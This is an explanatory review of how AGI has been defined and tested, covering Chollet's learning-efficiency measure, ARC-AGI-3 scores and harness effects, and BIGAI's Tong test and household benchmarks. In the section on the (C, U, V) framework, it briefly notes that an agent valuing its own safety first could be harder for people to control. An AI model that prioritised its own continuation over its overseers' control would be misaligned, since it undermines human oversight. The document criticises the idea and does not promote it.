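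Legg and Hutter said that a definition should ideally be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. Theirs is formal, but the choice of language makes it less objective than it looks, and testers can only approximate it. One attempt is Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which scores agents in computer-generated interactive environments and allows for agents that think at very different speeds. It is among the proposals in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

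The measure requires an agent that acts, because it counts the reward those actions earn. The actions can be typed characters, so the agent doesn't need a body. It doesn't need goals of its own either, because the environment supplies the reward. The desk machine is therefore not ruled out for lacking a body or its own goals.

The formula also doesn't measure how an agent acquired its abilities. An agent whose designers built in good strategies for a million simple environments would score as well as one that worked out those strategies itself.

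### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself. Developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, even if it hardly generalises. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

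His full formula includes weights for different tasks and levels of skill. Without them, the core for a system that has reached a given level of skill is roughly:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

"Priors" are what the system knew about the task at the start. "Experience" is the relevant information it received while learning, and "generalisation difficulty" is how much of the solution that experience left for the system to work out. Take two systems that learn a new card game equally well, with a difficulty of 0.5. If one began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.4, its efficiency is 1. If the other began with 0.5 and needed 2, its efficiency is 0.2, and it is a fifth as intelligent on this task despite playing just as well. (The numbers are invented. Chollet's exact quantities rest on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's do, so nobody can compute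 them either.)

Chollet concludes that comparing machines fairly with people requires tasks that rely only on knowledge both can be expected to have. His puzzles therefore use basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and avoid language and facts about the world.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. The doubt is reasonable. A doctor with forty years' experience may learn new things more slowly than her students, but few people would call her less intelligent for that. An AI that started with every professional skill but learned slowly would still put many professionals out of work. However, its skills would become outdated, and it would be slow to learn new ones. Chollet's measure is therefore a better guide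 to how a system will handle change than to what it can do now.

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, likewise defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Read literally, "any skill" includes swimming and carpentry, which would require a body or at least the use of one, but ARC Prize's tests include no such skills.

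### ARC-AGI-3

In the first version of Chollet's test, from 2019, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured input grid and the output it should become, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the second version made the rules harder to guess by requiring several steps, each depending on the result of the one before.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. On each turn the agent sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a square or undoing a move. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the agent what the objects are, what the actions do or what completes a level, so it has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels that share underlying rules and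 add new ones. ARC Prize does not publish most of the games it uses for scoring.

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system took with the number people needed when they played for the first time, rather than giving the percentage of games solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, when the benchmark launched, ARC Prize divided the human number by the system's and squared the result. If a person needed 10 actions, an AI that used 20 got 25% for that level, and one that used 100 got 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

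The human standard has varied. At launch, it was the second-best result among ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September results use the median among players who finished the level, and *VISTA* (2026) describes a version that awards up to 115% for beating the human standard. People have solved every game, but not everyone necessarily solves them all efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

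The best score reported at launch was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After ARC Prize rescored the results in April, the best was 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose rapidly.

| 2026 | System | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
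| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize published the September figures itself. The December figures are less reliable because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site.

### Why the same model gets two scores

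The two columns differ in the harness used. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and the same for every company's models. With it, a model keeps only its written notes between moves. The provider adapter lets a model use memory features that its developer built for general use. For GPT-6 Astra, private reasoning carries over between moves, and a summary replaces older material when the record grows too long.

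OpenAI had criticised the plain harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it kept working the game out afresh. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

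Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built to beat the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that are open to every customer. An experiment with Duke University shows why he excludes such harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness that relied on its makers' understanding of the game, and it scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on one they didn't.

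Astra's adapter contains no such understanding, so its extra 37 points must come from the model's own work, which the standard harness had partly discarded. As further evidence, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra probably spent much of its effort rediscovering things it had already worked out. In games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

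ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That is reasonable, since a good colleague leaves notes that somebody else could work from. But the human testers remembered their earlier thinking without writing it down. The adapter score therefore better measures whether Astra can learn these games as people do, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different tests.

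Other harnesses raise scores too. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its open-source harness, but a vendor's figure for its own product deserves less weight than ARC Prize's tests.

### What a high score shows about learning

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra's notes also suggest that it built models of how the games worked. It invented a shorthand for the objects and rules of each game. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened on screen.

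ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed solution. The designers also set the goal of each level, which the agent has to discover. When someone learns to run a shop or calm an angry customer, the effects of actions vary and neither the solution nor the goal is fixed.

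A deeper problem is that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning. The number of actions reflects only the experience a system gets inside the game, but Chollet's own definition requires a measure of intelligence to control for what the system learned beforehand as well. Keeping the games unpublished stops a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games.

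Claude Opus 5 may be an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

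The prize contests give another reason for caution. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, which is above Astra's score in the standard harness. This shows that a team can reach a high score with a system it built for the contest, but the conditions differed, so the two scores can't establish which system learns better. On ARC-AGI-2, a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, though nobody would expect it to handle general tasks such as drafting a contract.

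Low scores can also mislead. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text to find out how much of the difficulty was visual. The match was rough because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but people no longer had their advantage in the number of steps. Some of the human lead in March may therefore have come from seeing shapes and movement well rather than from learning rules well.

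Astra's result is good evidence that a machine can work out unfamiliar rules from very little interaction, which the models of early 2026 could barely do in these games. It is much weaker evidence that Astra meets ARC Prize's standard of being able to learn any skill that a person can. A more convincing test would include kinds of tasks that developers had no reason to train for, and would change them often. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is moving in that direction with ARC-AGI-4, which is planned for early 2027 and will require new ideas rather than the use of known ones.

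### Whether learning has to last

ARC-AGI-3 requires some memory, because a player who forgets the rules of level one will struggle with level four. But in the standard harness a model's notes last only as long as the game, so a high score doesn't show that the system would do any better if it played the same game again a week later.

Coping with the unfamiliar doesn't seem to require lasting memory. People with severe amnesia can reason their way through a new puzzle and forget it by the next day, and it would be odd to say that they hadn't used intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a forgetful agent loses points in environments that reward recalling events from long before, but it can still do well in others.

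Chollet's definition is harder to satisfy without lasting memory because it concerns acquiring skills. Someone who played the violin well on Monday but had to start again on Tuesday would not have acquired the skill in the usual sense. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is even more demanding. People take years to learn surgery or fluent Japanese, and each lesson builds on hundreds of earlier ones. A system that lost everything it had learned at the end of each session, as GPT-5 did in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, could not learn such skills the way people do, however quickly it learned a game.

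Testers could check whether a system's learning lasts by letting it learn one game, giving it fifty others, and then returning it to a new level of the first. If it needed far fewer actions than a copy that had never played that game, its learning would have lasted.

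## Zhu Song-Chun's definition: a self-directed agent among things and people

Zhu Song-Chun, a computer-vision researcher, thinks general intelligence includes noticing what needs doing and having values that make some things worth doing. At home or at work, people often have to notice a task before they can think about how to do it. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, the designers have already decided what counts as winning, although the agent has to discover it.

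Zhu gave up a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), according to the International Astronautical Federation's *AI child unveiled by award winning Chinese scientist in Beijing*. Yuan (2025) reports in *Song-Chun Zhu* that in January 2025 Zhu named three characteristics a general AI must have. It must be able to complete unlimited tasks, not just those on a fixed list. It must find tasks for itself in whatever situation it is in, which Zhu described with a Chinese idiom for "seeing what needs to be done". Its own values must drive its decisions, so that it doesn't passively follow data. The desk machine might meet the first condition for office work, but it does only the tasks people give it, so Zhu would not call it a general AI.

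The English translation of this interview uses "general purpose AI" rather than "AGI". The translator explains that the Chinese term can mean either, and that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. Usage varies even in official documents. Beijing's standard for testing the visual abilities of household systems, in force since September 2026, has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its English title (Beijing's market regulator, *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence in Family Environment*, 2026). Zhu means something closer to AGI, because he wants digital agents and robots to be able to represent everything people can. His definition is therefore a poor guide to what other Chinese researchers or officials mean by the term.

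Zhu also sees the definition as part of a contest between countries. He told Yuan that in an American "narrative", huge amounts of data and computing power are the only route to general AI. He prefers an approach he calls "small data, big tasks". In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds. But Zhu has a stake in the definition too, since it excludes his rivals' language models and favours the kind of agent his institute builds.

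### A task as a change in the world

BIGAI's test of general intelligence is the Tong test, named after the Chinese character for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should evaluate AGI in "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions", or DEPSI. This means that the agent has a body, its surroundings change while it acts, and it has to interact with people or other agents.

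They define a task as a pair of sets of states:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i for i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here *s* is a complete state of the environment, each function f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that the feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup with water, the initial set contains every state in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains every state in which it is full. Both sets include states with the curtains open and states with them closed. Tasks have to be defined by sets of states because nobody can restore a busy household to exactly the same state twice.

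Some features are physical, such as an object's position. Others are social, by which Peng and colleagues mean what agents believe about the physical world, expressed as probabilities. Suppose a man's glasses are in the kitchen but he is 90% sure they are in the bedroom. An agent that moves the glasses changes a physical state, while one that tells him where they are changes a social state. Tasks become harder as the agent has to control more of these states, so making a tool for use in another task is harder than pressing a button.

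The requirement of a body comes from the features Peng and colleagues expect an AGI to have, not from this notation. The notation also fits the desk machine's drug study, which begins in one set of states, where nobody knows whether the drug works, and ends in another.

### The five features

One of the features is the ability to do infinitely many tasks. Peng and colleagues argue that if 100 tasks are not enough to make a system general, neither are 101, and so on for any number. By the same reasoning, no number of grains of sand makes a heap. The argument shows that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but a system that can do ten million different tasks may still be general when one that can do ten is not. Infinitely many tasks can also be a low standard, since a simple program that adds numbers of any length can do infinitely many sums. The variety of the tasks matters more, and Peng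 and colleagues come closer to this when they say that an AGI must generalise to new tasks, not just to new data.

Self-driven task generation means that the agent decides what to do next without detailed instructions. Peng and colleagues imagine a household agent that comes across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor near some spilled coffee, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors. An agent that only followed orders might ignore the baby, throw away the money and hand over the scissors. These cases show that no list of instructions can cover everything, but an agent told to look after the household could handle all three by choosing its own subgoals. These examples therefore don't show that an agent needs final goals of its own, though there are other arguments for that kind of autonomy.

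The agent derives its tasks from its values, by which Peng and colleagues mean lasting preferences that don't depend on a particular task, such as preferring tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, "value" instead means the reward that the system can expect from a situation. Peng and colleagues call the third feature value alignment because designers would give the agent the same basic kinds of value as people, and the agent would learn from people how to weigh them. They also want separate systems to restrain the agent. The agent would therefore choose its tasks, but its designers would supply much of the basis for its choices.

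Causal understanding connects the values to actions. Hunger gives a monkey the task of getting a banana, but gravity prevents it from jumping two metres up to reach it, so it climbs the tree.

The remaining feature is embodiment. For Peng and colleagues, the body can be physical or virtual, and it doesn't have to look human.

### The messy table and the cup

Tidying a messy table involves most of these features. The task exists because someone, either the agent or another person, wants the table tidy. Physical laws limit the solutions, because a plate balanced on a glass will fall. The agent has to find a series of actions that tidies the table and keeps everything stable.

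Peng and colleagues score five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), with five levels for each. They also score values, on a scale that rises from survival through emotional and social values to the good of a group. Tidying a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. The hardest task an agent can complete in each dimension sets its level there, so its result is a profile of six numbers. The desk machine might reach the top level in language and the bottom level in motor skills.

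To measure an agent's values, the tester gives it no goal. For example, the agent enters a room where a cup stands close to the edge of a table. If it moves the cup to a safer place, Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that it values safety.

The cup is a better test of initiative than of values. An agent that leaves it alone may not have seen it, may not expect it to fall or may be unable to pick it up. An agent that moves it may have practised in thousands of simulated rooms with badly placed cups. A tester could rule out some of these explanations by asking the agent to move a cup and then varying the danger. An agent that values safety should react faster to a heavy glass above a crawling baby than to an empty paper cup, and should also notice other hazards, such as a pan handle sticking out from a stove. Consistent results would show that the agent reliably acts to prevent harm,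 but not whether it does so because of a value of its own or an instruction somebody gave it long before.

The ability scores have a similar problem. If a model lacks one of the abilities, the platform can supply it from a built-in library. Testers can therefore put a chatbot in a simulated kitchen, but its score for motor skills will then depend partly on the software that moves its hands.

### Values, skills and a cognitive architecture

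The Tong test concerns what an agent does. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, July 2026) describes what would happen inside the agent. V is its set of values, U is its set of skills, and C is the cognitive architecture that selects from both and makes plans. Zhu is an author of both papers.

The agent understands a scene through a parse graph, a diagram in which the points are objects or people and the lines are the relations between them. In a kitchen, one line might record that a pot is on the stove and another that the stove heats the pot. A hungry agent would go through these steps:

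1. **It selects values.** Hunger makes food the priority. A very diligent agent might finish its work first, because each agent has a profile of preferences.
2. **It selects skills.** It might need to recognise food, read a recipe and move its hands.
3. **It builds a parse graph** of the kitchen as it is now.
4. **It imagines future parse graphs** in which the selected values would be higher. In one, it has cooked a meal from scratch, and in another it has heated a ready meal in the microwave.
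5. **It finds a path** from the present graph to one of the future ones. That path is its task.
6. **It acts and learns.** If dinner tastes bad, it adjusts its skills and the way it selects values and skills.

The framework explains how an agent could find a task without anyone assigning one. The agent clearly chooses subgoals, but it is less clear whether it also chooses its final goals, because its designers provide its first values and new ones can appear as it learns. Zhu and his colleagues compare this with children, who acquire values partly by imitating their parents.

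They expect values to grow in three stages. The agent starts with its own interests, such as health, safety and comfort. Once it has satisfied these well enough, it begins to care about its relations with others, including reputation, etiquette and responsibility. Finally, it takes on the values of groups and societies, such as the rule of law. Its skills grow alongside its values, from seeing and moving to predicting what other people intend, and then to dealing with whole communities.

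This order doesn't always hold even for people, since a hungry parent may give the last of the food to a child. It is even harder to defend as a plan for machines, because He and colleagues don't show that an agent that cared about others from the start would be less intelligent, and an agent that puts its own safety first could be harder for people to control.

V includes urges, pleasure, comfort and "social affections", so states that function like some emotions can determine what the agent wants. U includes the skill of predicting other people's emotions. But the mathematics doesn't require the agent to feel anything, and theories of emotion differ on how much of emotion these functions leave out.

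Zhu and his colleagues define AGI as the process of learning in this space of cognition, skills and values. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because they describe a monkey's life in the same terms. The human-level standard excludes the monkey. They call an agent that reaches this level a "Tong Agent" and use the Tong test to judge whether it has, so the mathematical definition depends on the test for its threshold.

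### What the convergence results prove

He and colleagues also ask where an agent's learning would end. They say an agent's skills converge if those skills approach a fixed limit over time, and they define convergence for values and cognition in the same way. Convergence can be a kind of failure. A monkey's skills converge when it has learned everything its body and brain allow, and its values converge when it sees no reason to learn more. For example, monkeys may be able to rub sticks together, but they don't see why fire would be worth making.

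The proofs treat C, U and V as a single list of numbers, *z*, which changes according to a fixed equation. In the simplest case, the rate of change is *Az*, where *A* is a symmetric matrix (a table of numbers that is the same when its rows and columns change places). The solution is:

z(t) = e^(At) z(0)

The system converges if all the eigenvalues of *A*, its rates of growth in different directions, are negative. But every number in *z* then goes to zero. A skill that starts at 8 with a growth rate of −1 falls to about 2.9 after one unit of time and to 0.05 after five. If the numbers measure skill directly, the agent loses all its abilities and values. The equation describes successful learning only if the numbers measure distance from the mature state.

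A more useful case assumes that the agent's development always goes downhill on some function *F*, which He and colleagues call an energy:

dz/dt = −∇F(z), and therefore dF/dt = −‖∇F(z)‖²

The gradient ∇F(z) points in the direction in which *F* rises fastest. A square cannot be negative, so *F* never increases, and if it has a lower limit, it must approach a fixed value. The agent might still keep changing, so to prove that it settles too, He and colleagues add a technical condition on the shape of *F* near its lowest point and assume that the agent is already close to that point.

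One of their other results is an upper limit on the error from calculating a similar process in steps. This limit shrinks as the number of steps grows. Another result concerns getting stuck at a saddle point, where *F* slopes down in some directions and up in others. If two agents start there with a tiny difference between them, at least one will move away.

These results would be just as true if C, U and V stood for temperature, pressure and volume. Zhu and his colleagues don't say what *F* would be for an agent in a home, or why one function should govern both its skills and its values. They define two kinds of "completeness": the capacity to represent any scene as people reasonably would, and the capacity to find every future that serves the agent's values and a way to reach it. But they don't prove that any agent has either. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to expect a (C, U,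 V) agent to reach human level, or to keep good values if it does. Their account of how values create tasks has to be judged without support from the mathematics.

### Tong Tong

BIGAI's main example of such an agent is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl. The abstract of Zhu's 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, calls it a "self-conscious agent" whose plans come from its own values, desires and goals. Zhu described its history in the interview Geopolitechs published. At first its world was a table with toys, which it learned to pick up, move and stack. BIGAI then gave it a room to walk and dance in, followed by an apartment with a washing machine, where it interacted with parents, grandparents and a younger brother called Tian Tian. Later it went to a kindergarten and out into a simulated community. It now lives in an "AI Town", where one of its tasks was to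 question people and find out who was responsible for an incident involving a cat.

This history fits Zhu's idea of development well, because each new setting contains more things and people than the one before. But BIGAI's designers chose the settings and their order, and the investigation of the cat may have begun as a task they assigned.

BIGAI describes Tong Tong's progress in terms of a child's age, but its descriptions don't quite agree. The South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* gave the agent wide publicity when it made its debut in 2024. Zhu told China Daily at the time that its mind and values resembled those of a child of three or four. Global Times (2025) reported that the agent had been at the level of a two- to three-year-old at its debut, and that version 2.0 had reached that of a five- to six-year-old. *World's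 First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End* (Yin, Lu and Li, 2025) reported that the researchers expected it to have all the cognitive abilities of a six-year-old by late 2025. The Beijing government then announced that a forum in March 2026 would present TongAgents 3.0 as the world's first general intelligent agent (Beijing Municipal Government, *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference*, 2026).

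A single age is a poor summary of an agent's abilities. An agent could tidy a room as well as a six-year-old but be unable to climb a tree, tell a lie or recognise a friend's voice. The Tong test's six scores would be more informative, but people and other developers' models hold all the top places in BIGAI's public rankings, so the rankings don't show how Tong Tong compares.

### Language models in a simulated home

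*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest published results. The researchers tested 17 models that accept both text and images on eight kinds of household task, most of which combine several abilities. Each model controlled a virtual person in a simulated home. At every step it received three camera views and, for most tasks, a list of objects with their colours and positions, then chose from a menu of actions such as moving forward or picking something up. In one task, it had three minutes to prepare a dining table for three people.

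| Task | What the agent had to do | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Choose a present, for example for a sick friend | 69.1 (GPT-5) |
| Counting objects | Walk around a room and count things of a certain kind | 54.0 (o3) |
| Setting tables | Arrange a cluttered table sensibly | 28.7 (GPT-5) |
| Tidying up rooms | Put objects where they belong | 23.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Building blocks | Build a shape from a description or picture | 12.5 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |
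| Preparing baggage | Pack suitable things for a trip | 12.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Arrange blocks to match a picture | 8.0 (Grok 3) |
| Understanding buttons | Press buttons to find out what they control | 5.0 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, at 24.5. Averaging the best score on each task, whichever model earned it, would give only 27. The models did best at choosing gifts and counting, where they answered in words. They also answered in words about the buttons but did worst there, so the form of the answer cannot explain the whole difference. To understand the buttons, a model had to experiment and connect each result with the action that caused it.

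Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the models no separate memory system or other added tools. This makes the models simple to compare but probably lowers their scores, as ARC Prize's plain harness did for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers also didn't test people, because they assumed people could reliably do such everyday tasks, and they didn't make the eight tasks equally difficult. An average score of 24.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model has a quarter of a child's ability.

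The study also tests little of what is distinctive in Zhu's definition. The tester told the agent what to do in every task except two of the six kinds of room-tidying task. The "social activity" category consists of setting tables, tidying rooms and packing, none of which has to involve another person. Choosing a gift for a sick friend seems more social, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as object understanding, and the models did best on that task.

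### Later results

BIGAI has since tried to compare models with children directly. In *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) set out to measure an AI's "cognitive age" by giving GPT-4o and three other models eight household tasks. They concluded that the models performed far below six-year-olds on most of the tasks.

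The children didn't do these tasks, however. Peng and colleagues used 333 questionnaires in which parents rated whether their children, aged three to six, could do 124 things. They compared these ratings with the scores that researchers gave the models for controlling a virtual child. A parent who says that a six-year-old can pack a suitcase is probably thinking of a real suitcase, with an adult nearby to help.

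The choice of tasks also favours the children. Peng and colleagues removed abilities such as counting to ten, memory and calculation from the machine test because machines find them easy. This makes sense if the aim is to find weaknesses, but a "cognitive age" that leaves out what machines do well will be too low. The parents' ratings fell into only three groups (reasoning, movement and social interaction), which gives little support to the Tong test's division into six.

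Results for tasks with the same name vary greatly between the two studies. Some of the four models scored above 50 for packing a suitcase in the 2026 study, while no model scored above 12.4 in the 2025 study, where GPT-4o scored 8.2. The suitcases, the scoring rules and some model versions may have differed, but the gap is too large for either score to be a reliable measure of a general ability to pack.

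*Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to put the idea of unlimited tasks into practice. An agent wanders through a simulated home and records what it sees. Software turns the records into tasks, such as counting the chairs or finding the red table. Doing some of these produces new records and further tasks, and the software also recombines parts of old tasks to make new ones. Two rounds in ten homes produced 87,876 tasks. But most were variations on a few types, including counting, recognising and locating objects, so the large total is weak evidence of how general a system would have to be to do them all.

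Eight models and seven people tried a sample of 848 tasks, and the gap between them was much smaller than in the other household tests. In the ranking in BIGAI's *General Testing*, people average 74.7% and the best model, o3, 67.7%. People were far better at classifying objects, with 74% correct against 42% for the best model. Every model did better than people at counting reflections in mirrors, partly because the right answer was often zero and people tended to count the real objects.

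*NormAct* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent notices what matters without being told. The agent gets an ordinary goal that it can reach while either respecting or breaking an unspoken social rule, such as waiting its turn, asking permission or using a pedestrian crossing. In results given in BIGAI's *Specialized Testing*, models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.3% of cases but followed the rule in only 26.4%. When a separate program examined the scene and suggested the relevant rules beforehand, the rate of complete success rose from 24.2% to 46.7%. The models evidently had more knowledge of social rules than they applied, which supports BIGAI's view that asking questions about behaviour is a poor substitute for observing it. However, the test still assigns the agent its task, and following a rule during an assigned task is easier than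 finding a task of one's own.

BIGAI says it also has an autonomy test, in which agents define their own tasks at home, but the rankings in *General Testing* cover only the composite and generated tasks. At the end of November 2026, models from the 2025 study still held all five top places in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, so one cannot tell from these rankings whether current models still fail.

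### Whether any test could be decisive

Ben Goertzel, who helped spread the term AGI, doubts that any single test can settle whether a system has general intelligence. Like Chollet, he worries that engineers can build a specialised program to pass a test they know in advance. He also thinks partial progress is hard to measure, because general intelligence may depend on many parts working together. A system with most of those parts could still do badly, and a narrow program could beat it on every intermediate test.

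BIGAI's best reply is that the Tong test produces a profile of graded scores and is not a single test. Peng and colleagues insist that the platform must create new scenes every time so that agents cannot memorise them. Some scenes have no stated goal, which leaves developers less to prepare for. This is a good answer to the objection about fixed exams, at least as a design. The published studies are easier to prepare for because they use a few known task types. BIGAI also wants developers to train agents on the same platform, and an agent that had spent years in simulated apartments would find few surprises in another one. Testers could reduce this problem by moving the agent somewhere the platform had never generated, such as a ship's kitchen or a hospital ward.

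The reply is weaker against the point about partial progress. A specialised household robot could climb several levels of the Tong test without coming any closer to general intelligence. The six scores would show its weakness in language or learning only if the tests for those abilities went well beyond housework.

### Whether AGI requires such an agent

Zhu makes finding one's own tasks part of what general intelligence means. This has some plausibility, since a research assistant who needed instructions for every step, and never noticed that two tables contradicted each other, would seem to lack part of ordinary intelligence. But the desk machine can choose its own subgoals and would notice the contradiction, and it depends on somebody else only to give it a project.

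Suppose its owner told it to look for useful research and start whatever seemed most valuable. If it found good projects, that one instruction would have made it very close to Zhu's general AI. It would be strange to say it had not been generally intelligent the day before, when it had the same knowledge and skills. If it found nothing worth doing, the failure would show a real gap in its abilities. The *NormAct* results suggest that both can happen, since hints nearly doubled the models' success but the models still failed more than half the time.

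Zhu could answer that a purpose from an instruction is not the agent's own, but BIGAI's agents also receive their first values from their designers. A built-in value may last longer than an instruction and affect more of what the agent does, so we might expect the two agents to behave differently, but this doesn't make one more intelligent than the other.

The argument for including a body in the definition of AGI is weaker. Peng and colleagues argue that AGI's purpose is to serve people, so it must be able to take part in human life and industry. That is a reason to build household robots, but a desktop computer that designed medicines would also serve people. They also accept virtual bodies and say the aim is smooth communication between people and AGI. By that standard, the desktop computer might need only an on-screen character as its body.

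They make a better case for requiring DEPSI in testing. They say that only tests in DEPSI can properly assess abilities such as common sense, understanding other people's intentions and trust, and the *NormAct* results show that a model can know a rule without applying it. However, the test needs only a realistic situation in which nobody points out what matters. An office can provide that as well as a kitchen can, so a simulated home is necessary only for testing whether a system can cope with homes. For example, a tester could put a serious error in a file that the desk machine had no instructions to check, then see whether the machine told anyone. This would test the same thing as the cup at the edge of the table.

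BIGAI's own work so far gives little support to the claim as one about how AGI must be developed. Peng and colleagues call embodied AI a promising path towards AGI rather than the only one, and *The Tong Test* reports no test results. Tong Tong may show that an agent can learn through a simulated childhood, but that would not rule out other routes. Nor do the low scores of language models in simulated homes, because nobody had trained those models for the tasks. A fairer comparison would train a language model in the same simulator as Tong Tong and then test both in homes that neither had seen. Much of the evidence on learning with a body or among others comes from outside BIGAI.

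## Whether general intelligence needs goals of its own

Like Zhu, other researchers tie general intelligence to self-direction, arguing that intelligence as broad as a human's is unlikely, or even impossible, in a system without purposes of its own. If they are right, the desk machine lacks something essential, however good its research is. But "purposes of its own" could mean final goals that nobody else supplied, or only the persistence and initiative that the desk machine already shows in carrying out someone else's project.

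### Autonomous, cognitive and intentional agents

In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) try to describe what a generally intelligent system must be like rather than what it must do. They think such a system will probably have three properties, and that a system completely lacking any one of them cannot be generally intelligent.

- **An autonomous agent** senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of its own agenda. It prefers some situations to others and picks actions that lead towards them, though not always the best ones. An agent that acts at random isn't autonomous, and neither is an animal whose behaviour a parasite has taken over.
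- **A cognitive agent** can think about things other than what it senses at that moment, as people do when they plan or remember. A thermostat can't. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, could, because it generated possible answers and weighed the evidence for each.
- **An intentional agent** has internal states that are about things in the world. (This is a philosopher's term and has nothing to do with acting on purpose.) A person who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another. Kugele and Franklin think BERT, a language model from 2018, was in this position. It would have needed images, sounds or other experience to connect at least some of its words with things.

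They support each requirement with a general reason and with the problems that they associate with a deficit in people and other animals.

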